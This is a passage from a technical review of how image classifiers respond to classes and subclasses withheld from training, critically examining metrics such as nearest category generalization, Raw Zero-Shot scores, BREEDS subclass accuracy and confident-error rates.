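In two sets of experiments, researchers removed whole classes before training and then recorded the network's outputs for those classes. Weak features and low confidence don't show which known label a network would choose for a new kind of object, but these outputs come closer. Nearest category generalization counts a prediction as correct if it matches the label of the nearest training picture. Raw Zero-Shot defines no correct answer and measures the pattern of the outputs. Neither measures accuracy after remapping the removed classes to similar known labels.

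### Agreement with the nearest training picture

Yang and colleagues tested whether adversarial training changes how a network classifies images far from its training data. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its 20 superclasses as labels, and 100 ImageNet classes. They held out each of the ten digits in turn and three classes from each of the other datasets, for a total of 19 classes.

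For each held-out class they trained one ordinary network and four adversarially trained ones. One of the four used the standard adversarial objective. The other three used a variant called TRADES, with different settings. For a training picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, a network with output $f$ and a radius $r$, the TRADES loss is

$$\ell(f(x_i), y_i) \; + \; \beta \max_{\lVert x' - x_i \rVert_2 \le r} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x'), f(x_i)\big)$$

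The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the largest change in the output, measured by KL divergence, within distance $r$ of the training picture. The penalty has weight $\beta$, and the experiments used $r$ values of 2, 4 and 8.

The table shows how often the networks gave unseen pictures the label of the nearest training picture, averaged over the held-out classes. The ranges cover the four adversarially trained networks.

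| Collection | Even guessing | Pixel space, ordinary | Pixel space, adversarial | Feature space, ordinary | Feature space, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11% | 49% | 52–60% | 50% | 54–67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 24% | 34–37% | 82% | 82–85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 18% | 26–29% | 66% | 71–73% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1% | 4% | 4–6% | 12% | 13–16% |

In pixel space, each of the four adversarial versions beat ordinary training on all nine held-out classes from the three photograph collections. If the methods were equally good, a given version would do that by chance one time in 512. The effect ranged from ten points or more on CIFAR-10 to about two points at most on ImageNet. A second network design, DenseNet161, gave similar results. With airplanes held out, agreement rose from 34% to 49% with standard adversarial training and to 52% with TRADES.

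With trucks held out, TRADES raised agreement from 14.5% to 24.5% but lowered accuracy on the nine known classes from 88.5% to 64.1%.

It is also unclear whether the gain is desirable, because the nearest picture in pixel space often has an unsuitable label. Trucks have the most obvious similar label ("automobile") of the three classes held out from CIFAR-10, but ordinary networks agreed with the pixel-space target least often on trucks and most often on airplanes. In feature space the order reversed, though the differences were small (84% for trucks, 82% for deer and 80% for airplanes). One explanation is that the networks label many trucks "automobile" regardless of colours and layout. If so, higher pixel-space agreement could mean that fewer trucks get that label. The agreement figures can't settle this, because they don't record which label each truck received.

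The 82% in feature space is unsurprising, because the features come from a network already trained on the known labels. Such a network tends to place pictures with the same label close together, so the nearest neighbour's label is nearly the same thing as the network's own prediction. A second network that learns the same labels from those features will usually give the same label as the first, including for trucks. This may also be why adversarial training made so little difference there. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that pictures of one class vary less in feature space, so the penalty has less effect.

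### Skewed answers can beat even guessing

Yang and colleagues' own check against chance showed only that all 80 networks they tested assigned labels unevenly. A network can do this without using the picture, and if the targets are uneven too, its labels can still match them often.

Suppose the nearest training pictures of held-out airplanes are birds 45% of the time and ships 35% of the time, with the remaining 20% spread over the other seven classes. Suppose also that a network labels 50% of airplanes "bird" and 35% "ship", spreads the rest in the same way, and chooses each airplane's label at random. The expected agreement is

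$$0.50 \times 0.45 + 0.35 \times 0.35 + 7 \times 0.021 \times 0.029 \approx 0.35$$

That is more than three times the 11% that guessing evenly would give, and almost exactly the 36% that ordinary networks scored on real airplanes. The example shows that a network could score 36% even if its answers had nothing to do with the individual airplane. It doesn't show that the real networks were guessing, because the shares in the example are invented. A slight skew in the answers would be enough to produce the 14.5% that ordinary networks scored on trucks.

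Skew could also explain part of the gain from adversarial training. If the training made a network label airplanes "bird" more often in general, agreement would rise even if the labels depended no more on the individual picture. Calculating the shuffled baseline separately for each network would correct for this.

Yang and colleagues sorted the unseen pictures into five groups by distance from the training set and found that agreement was generally higher in the closer groups. This suggests that the answers are related to the individual pictures, since distance shouldn't matter otherwise. The evidence is weak, though, because the closest pictures may have more uniform targets. For example, a pale airplane against an empty sky is close to many training pictures, most of which are probably birds or ships. On MNIST, distance and agreement had no clear relation.

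Results also varied widely by digit. Ordinary networks chose the nearest picture's label for 76% of the held-out 4s but only 27% of the held-out 1s. Yang and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they mention that 4s and 9s look alike, which would also make a held-out 4 one of the easier cases for a remapping test.

### Unseen pictures outside the trained radius

In adversarial training, the network learns to give the same answer for pictures close to each training picture. If the unseen pictures were that close, higher agreement would follow directly from the training objective. To check whether they were, Yang and colleagues compared the distance from an unseen picture to its nearest training picture with the distance from that training picture to the closest altered version that changes the network's label. They searched for that altered version with six attacks.

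The unseen pictures were almost always further from the training picture than the nearest successful attack was. In 186 of 190 cases, covering the 19 held-out classes, five training methods and two spaces, fewer than 2% of them were closer. A small, well-chosen change to an automobile picture can therefore make the network label it "ship", while a truck picture much further away still gets the label "automobile". The region that the network labels "automobile" extends a long way in some directions and ends abruptly in others.

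A wider radius in training didn't produce steadily higher agreement either. On CIFAR-10, average agreement was 34% with a radius of 2, 37% with 4 and 34% with 8. The higher agreement therefore probably doesn't come simply from stretching the protected zone until it reaches the unseen pictures. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the inductive bias of adversarially trained networks, meaning the kind of solution such training tends to find, but they don't identify the mechanism. These networks may rely more on broad patterns of colour and shape. Pixel distance depends on the same patterns, so both would tend to give the same neighbours.

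They also tried to raise agreement directly. For each training picture, they considered the whole region that is closer to it than to any training picture with a different label:

$$P_i = \{\, x : \lVert x - x_i \rVert_2 \le \lVert x - x_j \rVert_2 \ \text{ for every } j \text{ with } y_j \neq y_i \,\}$$

Each training picture has a region of inputs that are closer to it than to any other training picture. A network that kept its answer constant throughout each region would always give an input the same answer as the nearest training picture. The exact region has nearly as many boundaries as there are training pictures, so the experiments used three approximations: one based on a random sample of the boundaries, an ellipsoid, and a ball whose radius depends on the distance to the nearest picture with a different label.

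The sampled version reached 42% agreement on deer and 30% on trucks, both higher than TRADES. But its accuracy on the known classes was only 48% and 41%, compared with nearly 89% for ordinary training. A program that looks up the nearest training picture would reach 100% agreement by definition, however badly it classified ordinary test pictures. High agreement therefore isn't evidence of a good classifier unless accuracy on the known classes has also stayed high.

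Yang and colleagues also prove that giving a novel input the nearest label can be much easier than detecting that it is novel. In their simplest example, each input is a position on a line. Examples of one class usually fall between 1 and 2, but with small probability $\varepsilon$ they fall between 3 and 4. The other class is the mirror image on the negative side. The novel inputs lie between 5 and 6, or between −6 and −5.

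A sample of 32 training examples has at least a 99% chance of including both classes in their common positions. A learner can then put the boundary near zero and label every novel input by the side it falls on. To detect novelty, it must also distinguish the familiar range, 3 to 4, from the unfamiliar range, 5 to 6, so it needs examples from the rare regions. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, only about one example in 1,000 comes from those regions. For $C$ classes, the number of examples needed grows as $C \log C$ for labelling and as $C / \varepsilon$ for detection.

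The theorem is consistent with the results for Galápagos fur seals, which detectors accepted as known while networks often gave them the sensible label "sea lion". But the theorem only shows that such cases can exist. In the example, each novel input lies just beyond one known class. Trucks arguably lie just beyond automobiles in this way, but airplanes don't fit as well because they resemble both birds and ships.

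### Corrupted pictures and the link with accuracy

Nearest category generalization also applies to altered pictures of known classes. Yang and colleagues trained networks on all the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, then tested them on 255 sets of pictures with noise, blur, snow and other corruptions, each at five strengths.

In pixel space, the network trained with TRADES at a radius of 2 agreed with the nearest training picture more often than the ordinary network did on all 255 sets. Its agreement was 1.35 times as high on CIFAR-10, 1.36 on CIFAR-100 and 1.66 on ImageNet. In feature space the advantage almost disappeared, with ratios of 1.00, 1.07 and 1.09. Networks that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pixel-space advantage when the radius was large enough. The adversarially trained network scored higher on only 51 of 90 sets at a radius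 of 0.25, but on 88 at a radius of 1.

Corrupted pictures still have a correct label, so agreement can be compared with accuracy. Under the strongest Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel), the ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 66% of the pictures on which it agreed with the nearest training picture and 27% of the others. A significant difference of this kind appeared on 87 of the 90 CIFAR-10 sets. Yang and colleagues infer from this that higher agreement may be desirable, because it could encourage better predictions on corrupted pictures.

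There is a simpler explanation. When two imperfect judges agree, they are more likely to be right than when they disagree, even if neither influences the other. Let $t$ be the network's accuracy and $a$ the share of pictures whose nearest training picture has the correct label. If their errors are unrelated and spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{t a}{t a + (1-t)(1-a)/9}$$

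The ordinary network's overall accuracy under this noise was 36%. If we assume the nearest picture is right 30% of the time, the formula gives 68% accuracy when the two agree, and the same reasoning gives 30% when they disagree. The measured values were 66% and 27%, so simple arithmetic can produce nearly the whole difference between the two cases. The measured agreement, 22%, is somewhat higher than the 16% these assumptions predict, so the two sets of answers are probably not completely unrelated.

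For the network trained with TRADES, the assumptions predict 89% against 62%, but the measured figures were closer, at 77% against 63%. Its extra agreement seems to have included many shared mistakes. These results give little reason to think that raising agreement would make a network more accurate.

The network trained with TRADES held up better under this noise. Its accuracy fell from 71% at the weakest level to 68% at the strongest, while the ordinary network's fell from 76% to 36%. This is a benefit of adversarial training for known classes, but it doesn't show that agreement with the nearest picture was the cause.

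### Leaving out each class in turn

In Raw Zero-Shot, Kotyan and colleagues held out all ten CIFAR-10 classes, one at a time, so each network design has ten results instead of three. They did the same with Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and with ten superclasses assembled from ImageNet. They used every picture of each held-out class, which was 6,000 per class for CIFAR-10.

The Davies-Bouldin Metric measures how closely the outputs for one unseen class cluster around their average. Lower values are supposed to be better on both metrics. The table gives results for six of the eight designs tested on CIFAR-10. LeNet is a small, early network, and CapsNet is a capsule network, which passes information between small groups of units.

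| Network | Davies-Bouldin Metric | Amalgam Metric, preprint | Amalgam Metric, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 0.43 | 386 | 97 |
| LeNet | 0.54 | 474 | 116 |
| WideResNet | 0.58 | 660 | 417 |
| VGG | 0.61 | 646 | 271 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 658 | 315 |
| ResNet | 0.64 | 655 | 234 |

Kotyan and colleagues conclude that CapsNet has the best features, followed by LeNet, and that deeper networks gain accuracy but lose feature quality. Whether their results support these conclusions depends on what produces a good score on the two metrics.

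The Davies-Bouldin Metric can be rewritten in a form that makes this clearer. With $z_j$ for the output on picture $j$ and $G$ for the average output,

$$\text{DBM}^2 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert z_j \rVert^2 - \lVert G \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right increases with confidence, from $1/9$ if every output spreads its probability evenly over the nine labels to 1 if every output puts all its probability on one label. The second term is large if the pictures tend to get the same answer. If every picture gets the same output, the two terms cancel and the score is a perfect zero, whether that output is an even spread, a confident "automobile" or a confident "frog".

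The metric also falls when a network becomes less confident, even if none of its labels change. Suppose a network labels every truck with full confidence, calling 70% of them "automobile" and spreading the rest evenly over the other eight labels. It scores 0.71. Averaging each output with a uniform distribution over the nine labels leaves every truck's top label unchanged but halves its distance from the mean output. The score falls to 0.35, which counts as a large improvement in the features under this metric.

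Kotyan and colleagues report in the journal version that adversarial training lowered ResNet's score from 0.63 to 0.43, and that label smoothing lowered it to 0.52. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct label slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among the other labels. It is designed to reduce confidence, and adversarial training often does so too, which matters when comparing these scores. CapsNet's scores may also be on a different scale, since capsule networks usually score each label separately instead of using softmax. The journal version also gives two values for the same undefended CapsNet, 0.43 in one place and 0.10 in another.

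The results are still useful evidence that the networks don't label pictures of an unseen class at random. A network that gave each picture a random label out of nine, with full confidence, would score 0.94. If its confidence were only 0.76, the average that Hein and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 pictures, it would still score about 0.69. Most of the networks score below that, so they seem to respond somewhat alike to pictures of an unseen class. The metric doesn't show whether they do so by choosing a similar label or by falling back on a default.

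### A questionable stand-in for the truth

The Amalgam Metric compares the tested network's summed outputs with those of a reference network that trained on all the classes. With $H_k$ and $H'_k$ for their respective sums for known label $k$, and $N$ classes in total,

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \lvert H'_k - H_k \rvert$$

For 6,000 trucks, the tested network's sums $H_k$ add up to 6,000. The reference network's sums would add up to the same total only if its remaining values were rescaled after dropping "truck". Judging by the numbers in the preprint, this rescaling seems not to have been done. If the reference network gives trucks an average of 0.98 for "truck", its other nine values add up to only 120 over all the pictures. The metric must then lie between $(6000 - 120)/9 \approx 653$ and $(6000 + 120)/9 = 680$, regardless of how the two networks distribute their values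 among the nine labels.

The preprint's values for ResNet, DenseNet and WideResNet are between 655 and 660, inside that narrow range. Without rescaling, an accurate reference network guarantees a poor score, because it assigns almost no probability to the other labels. LeNet could then score better just because it assigns a lower probability to "truck" when shown a truck. This would undermine the claim that deeper networks have worse features, insofar as that claim depends on the preprint's version of this metric.

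The journal version has much lower values for CIFAR-10, which would fit a corrected calculation. CapsNet and LeNet still have the two best scores. But the values for the other two datasets are unchanged, and on Fashion MNIST they are also high enough to suggest that a rescaling step was missed.

Correct rescaling doesn't resolve Peterson and colleagues' objection that a network isn't guaranteed to have learned the correct similarities. This can matter a lot with label smoothing, which raised ResNet's Amalgam score from 234 to 593. Kotyan and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the network learned features specific to each class. A more direct explanation is that label smoothing trains the reference network to spread its leftover probability evenly. The metric then measures how far the tested network is from an even spread, so a network that sensibly concentrated on "automobile"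 would be penalised.

Adversarial training improved the Amalgam score for seven of the eight designs, most clearly for ResNet, from 234 to 87. Better second choices could explain this, but so could both networks becoming less confident, because the difference between two even spreads of probability is zero. Two networks that gave every label equal probability, whatever the input, would get a perfect score on both metrics.

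### Correlations with adversarial attacks

Kotyan and colleagues also tested whether the two metrics are related to how easily small changes to a picture can fool a network. For each design, they used five methods to attack a network trained on all ten classes, and measured the average size of the changes to each class's pictures. They then correlated that size with each metric's value for the same class when it was held out. Five attacks on 12 combinations of design and picture collection gave 60 correlations per metric, each computed over ten classes.

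All 60 correlations with the Davies-Bouldin Metric were negative, so classes with tighter clusters tended to need larger changes. For ResNet, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to −0.76. Only 11 of the 60 had a p-value below 0.05. The consistent sign is some evidence of a relationship, but weaker evidence than 60 independent results would provide, because the correlations reuse the same ten classes.

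The correlations with the Amalgam Metric were stronger, and 36 of the 60 had a p-value below 0.05, but nearly all were positive. A larger change normally means that a class was harder to attack, and a higher Amalgam score is supposed to mean worse features. Read that way, the classes with worse features were harder to attack. This contradicts the result for the other metric, although Kotyan and colleagues describe both results as evidence of a link between feature quality and attacks.

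The correlations are also identical in the preprint and the journal version, although the Amalgam scores for CIFAR-10 changed considerably between them, so it is unclear which scores the published correlations were computed from. The consistent result for clustering may be worth following up, preferably with a measure that doesn't reward low confidence, but it isn't strong evidence that a network with sensible answers for unseen classes will resist attacks.

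### How much the features retain

A network may hold information about an unseen class that never reaches its output. A ResNet50 summarises each picture in 2,048 features, and a last layer with nine labels reduces these to nine scores. To check the features for this information, researchers can replace the last layer with a new classifier, trained on the features with labels for the unseen classes.

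*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) introduces ImageNet-CoG, a benchmark that holds out whole classes and sorts them by how far their meanings are from those of the known classes. The known classes are the usual 1,000 from ImageNet. The unseen classes come from the rest of the full ImageNet collection, excluding categories that contain a known class, categories of people, and classes with fewer than 782 pictures. Further filtering left 5,146 unseen classes.

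They measured distance with Lin similarity, which is based on how specific two categories' lowest common ancestor is. If $p(c)$ is the share of all categories that fall under $c$, then $\mathrm{IC}(c) = -\ln p(c)$ is higher for narrower categories, and for classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ with lowest common ancestor $m$,

$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2 \, \mathrm{IC}(m)}{\mathrm{IC}(c_1) + \mathrm{IC}(c_2)}$$

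In a hierarchy of 1,000 categories, two single classes have a similarity of 0.67 if their common ancestor covers ten categories, and 0.10 if it covers 500. Because the formula counts categories instead of steps, it depends less on how many levels each part of the hierarchy has.

Sariyildiz and colleagues scored each unseen class by its similarity to the closest known class. They used this score only to rank the unseen classes, though the closest known class would also be a natural target in a remapping test. They divided the ranking into five levels of 1,000 classes each, from most similar to most distant. For each level, they trained a new linear classifier on features from a frozen network and tested it on 50 pictures per class.

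Accuracy fell at every step from the first level to the fifth for all 31 networks. To check whether the distant classes were just harder to classify, the researchers also retrained a whole ResNet50 on each level. The frozen features fell further behind the retrained network as distance increased, which suggests that they contained less of the information needed for distant classes.

Networks that did better on known classes did not always do better on unseen ones. Two small vision transformers clearly beat ResNet50 on known classes but were slightly worse on the most distant level. MixUp and CutMix, which train on blended pictures and labels, improved accuracy on known classes but not on unseen ones. Several networks trained without labels did better than ResNet50 on all five levels. Adversarial training did not seem to do any harm. Networks pretrained on large web collections did well too,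 but their training data probably included some of the "unseen" classes.

Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification*, compared how well different layers of a network separate classes it never saw. They took seven networks pretrained on ImageNet, from ResNet50 to newer designs such as ConvNeXt V2, and trained them to recognise 15 Chinese calligraphers from single characters, holding out five others. At each layer, they clustered 500 pictures from each unseen calligrapher without using the names, then compared the clusters with the true calligraphers. Their score, normalised mutual information, is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

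At each network's best layer, the score for unseen calligraphers ranged from 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for known ones. Accuracy on the known calligraphers predicted the unseen score poorly. PoolFormer and ConvNeXt V2 both reached 99% accuracy, but PoolFormer scored 0.79 on the unseen calligraphers and ConvNeXt V2 only 0.63. In some networks the unseen score leveled off or fell during training while accuracy continued to improve.

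Deeper layers tended to separate the unseen calligraphers better, but in four of the seven networks the best layer was an intermediate one. The curves had similar shapes when the researchers repeated the test with five kinds of flower from CIFAR-100 that are not among ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. The scores are somewhat optimistic because Gerritz and colleagues needed the true labels to identify the best layer. Five classes per test is also a small number for ranking network designs. Still, the results suggest that a network's last layers can lose distinctions made by earlier ones.

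### Why separable features can still give a silly label

Suppose a network has only two features and two labels. Its "automobile" score is twice the first feature, and its "ship" score is twice the second. Automobiles have features of (3, 0) and ships (0, 3). Unseen trucks have features close to (2, 2.5), a tight cluster well away from both known classes. A new classifier could identify them perfectly by adding the two features, since the total is about 4.5 for trucks and 3 for the others. But the existing last layer gives trucks about 4 for "automobile" and 5 for "ship", so the network labels every truck "ship".

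If the trucks were at (2.5, 2) instead, they would be just as easy to separate, but the network would label every one "automobile", and remapped accuracy would rise from 0% to 100%. ImageNet-CoG would give both networks the same score, because it trains a new classifier that learns where the trucks are. A remapping test keeps the original last layer, which was trained without trucks.

Conversely, a network might respond only to wheels and windscreens and give trucks and buses exactly the same features as automobiles. If both were unseen classes with "automobile" as their target, the network would score 100%, although no classifier could use its features to tell a truck from a bus. A network with more detailed features might separate trucks from buses perfectly but label half of the images "ship".

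## Experiments that hold out subclasses of a known class

When experimenters hold out an entire class, someone has to decide which known label suits it best. A network that labels half the unseen trucks "ship" has done badly only if "automobile" was the better answer. Experimenters can avoid most of the argument over that choice by holding out only some subclasses of a class. The superclass label is then true, as with the Dalmatian, and the score is ordinary accuracy on kinds of dog, bear or chair that were missing from training.

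### A true label and a similar one

Whether a label is true of a held-out subclass or only similar to it depends partly on what the experimenter calls the label. In one of Santurkar and colleagues' BREEDS tasks, a network is trained to give one label to limousines, convertibles, school buses and mopeds, then tested on whether it gives that label to trailer trucks and garbage trucks. The label is "motor vehicle", which is true of trucks. If the experimenter had called it "passenger vehicle", the same experiment would have been a remapping test. The network's outputs would have been the same, because networks receive labels as numbers and the name has no effect on training.

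A BREEDS class that includes mopeds and school buses gives the network some evidence during training that the label is broad, whereas CIFAR-10's automobile class is much narrower. A truck is probably easier to classify under the BREEDS label than under "automobile", so good results on held-out subclasses may not carry over to remapping tests.

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) describes a way to compare new subclasses with unseen classes using the same pictures. It selects 100 of ImageNet's dog breeds. One network learns them as a single class, alongside 99 other kinds of object, and another learns them as 100 separate classes. A breed outside the 100 is then a new subclass for the first network and an unseen class for the second. The experiment tests whether the networks flag such breeds as new, so a confident "dog" from the first network would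 count as a failure even though it is correct. An experimenter could also use these networks to compare how often the first answers "dog" with how often the second picks a similar breed.

Superclass labels can still be debatable. In the BREEDS task with 30 superclasses, networks learn "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples. The held-out fruits are buckeyes, acorns and two ImageNet classes for corn, "corn" and "ear". Botanists classify all of these as fruits, but "vegetable" is also one of the 30 labels, and a network that labels corn a vegetable is marked wrong. Another task counts tractors and forklifts as trucks. Such cases are a small part of the benchmark.

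### How BREEDS divides its classes

Santurkar and colleagues corrected the WordNet hierarchy by hand so that it groups things by appearance. To make a task, they chose a depth in the corrected hierarchy and took the categories at that depth as superclasses, leaving out any with too few ImageNet classes below them. They then drew the same number of subclasses for each superclass and randomly assigned half to training and half to testing.

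| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each (training + test) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 + 10 | "bird": trained on quail and penguins, tested on geese and albatrosses |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 + 4 | "musical instrument": trained on pianos and maracas, tested on guitars and violins |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 + 2 | "bear": trained on sloth bears and American black bears, tested on polar bears and brown bears |
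| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 + 2 | "truck": trained on fire engines and pickups, tested on tractors and forklifts |

Because the assignment is random, neither half should be harder on average. All the pictures come from ImageNet, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to a change of source.

The design also makes the chance level simple. Each superclass contributes about the same number of test pictures, so a network that always gave the same answer would score about the same as one that picked superclasses at random, or about 6% on Living-17. A remapping test with only one or two held-out classes can't as easily rule out that a network scored well because its default answer happened to be correct.

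### Sorting pictures into unnamed groups

A low score would mean little if the held-out subclasses shared no visible features with the known ones. Santurkar and colleagues therefore gave a version of the task to online workers, who saw 20 pictures from each of two unnamed superclasses and sorted 12 new pictures into the two groups. In the main condition the new pictures showed held-out subclasses, and in a control condition they showed the same subclasses as the examples.

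People were only slightly less accurate on the held-out subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. They were also more accurate with these superclasses than with groups that other researchers had taken automatically from WordNet, even when the subclasses were familiar.

For comparison, the researchers also tested their best network, a DenseNet-121, on pairs of superclasses. They counted its answer as correct if it gave the right superclass a higher probability than the other one in the pair, regardless of the probabilities it gave the remaining labels. The network was clearly better than people on known subclasses but worse on held-out ones.

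This comparison is uneven because the held-out breeds were new only to the network. People couldn't rely on a definition without the names, but anyone who sees 20 dogs will recognise them as dogs, and most adults have seen a Great Pyrenees or something like it. The human results show that the pictures contain enough information for the task, but not that people could learn the category from so few examples.

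The pairs also avoid many of the hard cases. Each superclass was paired with three others at random, so "fruit" and "vegetable" had only about a one in five chance of being paired. A network that gave an image of a Great Pyrenees a probability of 0.5 for "bear" and 0.3 for "dog" would be wrong in the full task but right in a pairing of dogs with snakes.

### How far accuracy fell

On the full tasks, accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. For the last column, the researchers retrained only the network's last layer, using labelled pictures of the held-out subclasses.

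| Task | Even guessing | Known subclasses | Held-out subclasses | Held-out, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 7.7% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 3.3% | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 5.9% | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 3.8% | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy drops by 29 to 46 percentage points on the new subclasses, a large loss for a change that barely affects people. But 41.8% accuracy on Non-living-26 is still about eleven times the chance level, so the networks' answers for new subclasses are far from random.

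The tasks are hard to compare because they differ in the number of labels and training pictures as well as in how narrow their superclasses are. Narrower superclasses contain more similar subclasses, which should make the shift milder. Within a task, accuracy on known subclasses was fairly even across superclasses, but the drop on held-out subclasses varied widely. The same variation between classes makes a remapping test on trucks alone very uninformative.

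Among six networks, from the early AlexNet to DenseNet-121, those that were more accurate on known subclasses tended to keep a larger share of that accuracy on new ones. Depth alone made little difference among the ResNets. The 18-layer, 34-layer and 50-layer versions scored 58.2%, 59.7% and 58.2% on held-out subclasses in Living-17.

Retraining the last layer recovered much of the loss. The share recovered is

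$$\frac{A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{held-out}}}{A_{\text{known}} - A_{\text{held-out}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy from the table. It was 58% on Entity-13 and 81% on Living-17, with the other two tasks in between. The features therefore contained much of what the network needed to recognise the new subclasses, but the original last layer didn't use it correctly. This is what happened to the trucks in the two-feature example, which were easy to separate and still came out as ships. The recovered figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the learning rate for the retraining by its test accuracy. Networks trained entirely on the held-out subclasses did better still, so the features had also lost something.

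Santurkar and colleagues then chose the splits deliberately instead of at random. The held-out subclasses shared a close parent category with the training subclasses in the easier version and were further from them in the hierarchy in the harder version. Accuracy on known subclasses hardly changed, but accuracy on held-out ones was considerably lower in the harder version. Retraining the last layer brought all the versions to similar accuracy. Distance in the hierarchy therefore seems to have affected mainly how the last layer used the features, at least over the distances found within one superclass.

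### Adversarial training and other interventions

Santurkar and colleagues also tried several training methods that reduce a network's sensitivity to changes in the picture. They judged them mainly by relative accuracy, the share of known-subclass accuracy that a network keeps on held-out subclasses. None raised it by more than a few percentage points.

The adversarial training experiments used two networks and two limits on the size of the image changes, so the raw accuracies for the four tasks give 16 comparisons with ordinary training. The largest gain in relative accuracy was 1.9 points, for ResNet-50 on Entity-13, and relative accuracy fell in all four comparisons on Living-17. In the experiments with the nearest training picture, adversarial training had raised pixel-space agreement by ten points or more on CIFAR-10. That advantage almost disappears when answers are scored against true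 labels. The datasets and networks differ, but the contrast supports the suspicion that agreement with the nearest picture is a poor substitute for a correct answer.

Hiding a random block of each training picture had similarly small effects, helping on some tasks and hurting on others. Adding Gaussian noise lowered both accuracy and relative accuracy on every task, although Santurkar and colleagues expect that a better choice of noise level would bring the results close to those of adversarial training.

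Training on stylised pictures also gave lower accuracy than ordinary training. Stylising repaints the training images in the styles of artworks, so that texture no longer predicts the label and the network has to rely more on shape. On Living-17, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 79.2% on known subclasses and 44.0% on held-out ones, against 92.0% and 58.2% with ordinary training. Texture can be a shortcut, but Santurkar and colleagues suggest that it may be an important feature for these tasks. That seems plausible for animals, since an unfamiliar kind of snake has scales like those of the known kinds.

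Adversarial training looked somewhat better after the last layer was retrained, and Santurkar and colleagues take this as a sign that such training produces more general features. The raw figures only partly support this. With the smaller limit on adversarial changes, ResNet-50 gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points over ordinary training on the four tasks, but ResNet-18 lost between 0.4 and 1.8.

### Confident mistakes on new breeds, species and ages

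Accuracy leaves open whether a network gives some warning when it mislabels a new subclass. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020), tested this on pictures that were unfamiliar but still had a correct label. They divided three collections by subclass or attribute:

- Cats and dogs, with 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds in training, and 5 dog breeds and 3 cat breeds held out.
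- Mammals, birds, fish, and a combined group of reptiles and amphibians, with half of the ImageNet species in each group held out.
- Faces labelled by gender, with ages 18 to 59 in training and younger and older people held out.

Li and Hoiem sorted the species by their ImageNet class numbers and trained on the first half. ImageNet tends to number related species consecutively, so the two halves are probably less alike than in BREEDS.

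With a ResNet-18, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 9.5% for cats and dogs, from 10.4% to 29.1% for the animal groups and from 2.8% to 14.7% for faces. To measure confident mistakes, Li and Hoiem introduced a score called E99. With $\hat{y}_i$ for the network's answer on picture $i$, $y_i$ for the correct label and $c_i$ for the confidence,

$$\text{E99} = \frac{\text{number of pictures with } c_i \ge 0.99 \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i}{\text{number of pictures with } c_i \ge 0.99}$$

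If confidence were an accurate probability, E99 would be below 1%. On familiar pictures it was 0.4% for cats and dogs, 1.3% for the animal groups and 0.5% for faces. The table gives E99 on unfamiliar pictures, and the full values are in the appendix of the preprint, *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018).

| Remedy | Cats and dogs, new breeds | Animal groups, new species | Faces, new ages |
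|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of ten networks, with scaling | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Distillation | 3.6% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Distillation with extra unlabelled pictures | 2.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Bayesian method, with scaling | 2.8% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

Without a remedy, a 99% confident answer was about 13 times as likely to be wrong on new breeds as on known ones. Networks may be less confident about unfamiliar pictures on average, but they still make enough confident mistakes that high confidence is unreliable. Li and Hoiem suggest this happens because training does not constrain the output in regions with almost no training pictures.

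Temperature scaling, which evens out the softmax values, more than halved E99 in all three collections. It would leave remapped accuracy unchanged because it doesn't reorder those values. Li and Hoiem chose the temperature using familiar pictures held back from training, and it was too low to reduce confidence enough on unfamiliar pictures.

Averaging ten networks was the best method overall, because networks with different random starting points tend to make different predictions on unfamiliar pictures. It took ten times as much computation and improved accuracy only slightly. For example, the error rate on new species fell from 29.1% to 27.4%. The Bayesian method, which approximates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network and averaging the results, came second overall. A single network distilled from the ten did very well on faces by this measure but not on animals, and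 it slightly raised the error rate on new breeds and new ages.

E99 doesn't measure how many answers reach 99% confidence, so a network can improve its score by rarely reaching that level. Distillation makes networks less confident, which could account for some of the distilled networks' low E99 values on faces.

Li and Hoiem also tried lowering confidence more for pictures that a novelty detector flagged. This did no better than ordinary scaling, because they tuned it on pictures with little that was new, and the tuning usually set the weight on novelty to zero. When they tuned the method on some of the unfamiliar faces, it beat even the ten-network average on log loss. A developer would need a small set of differently collected pictures to get this benefit, which Li and Hoiem recommend obtaining.

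### Held-out subclasses that fit their class poorly

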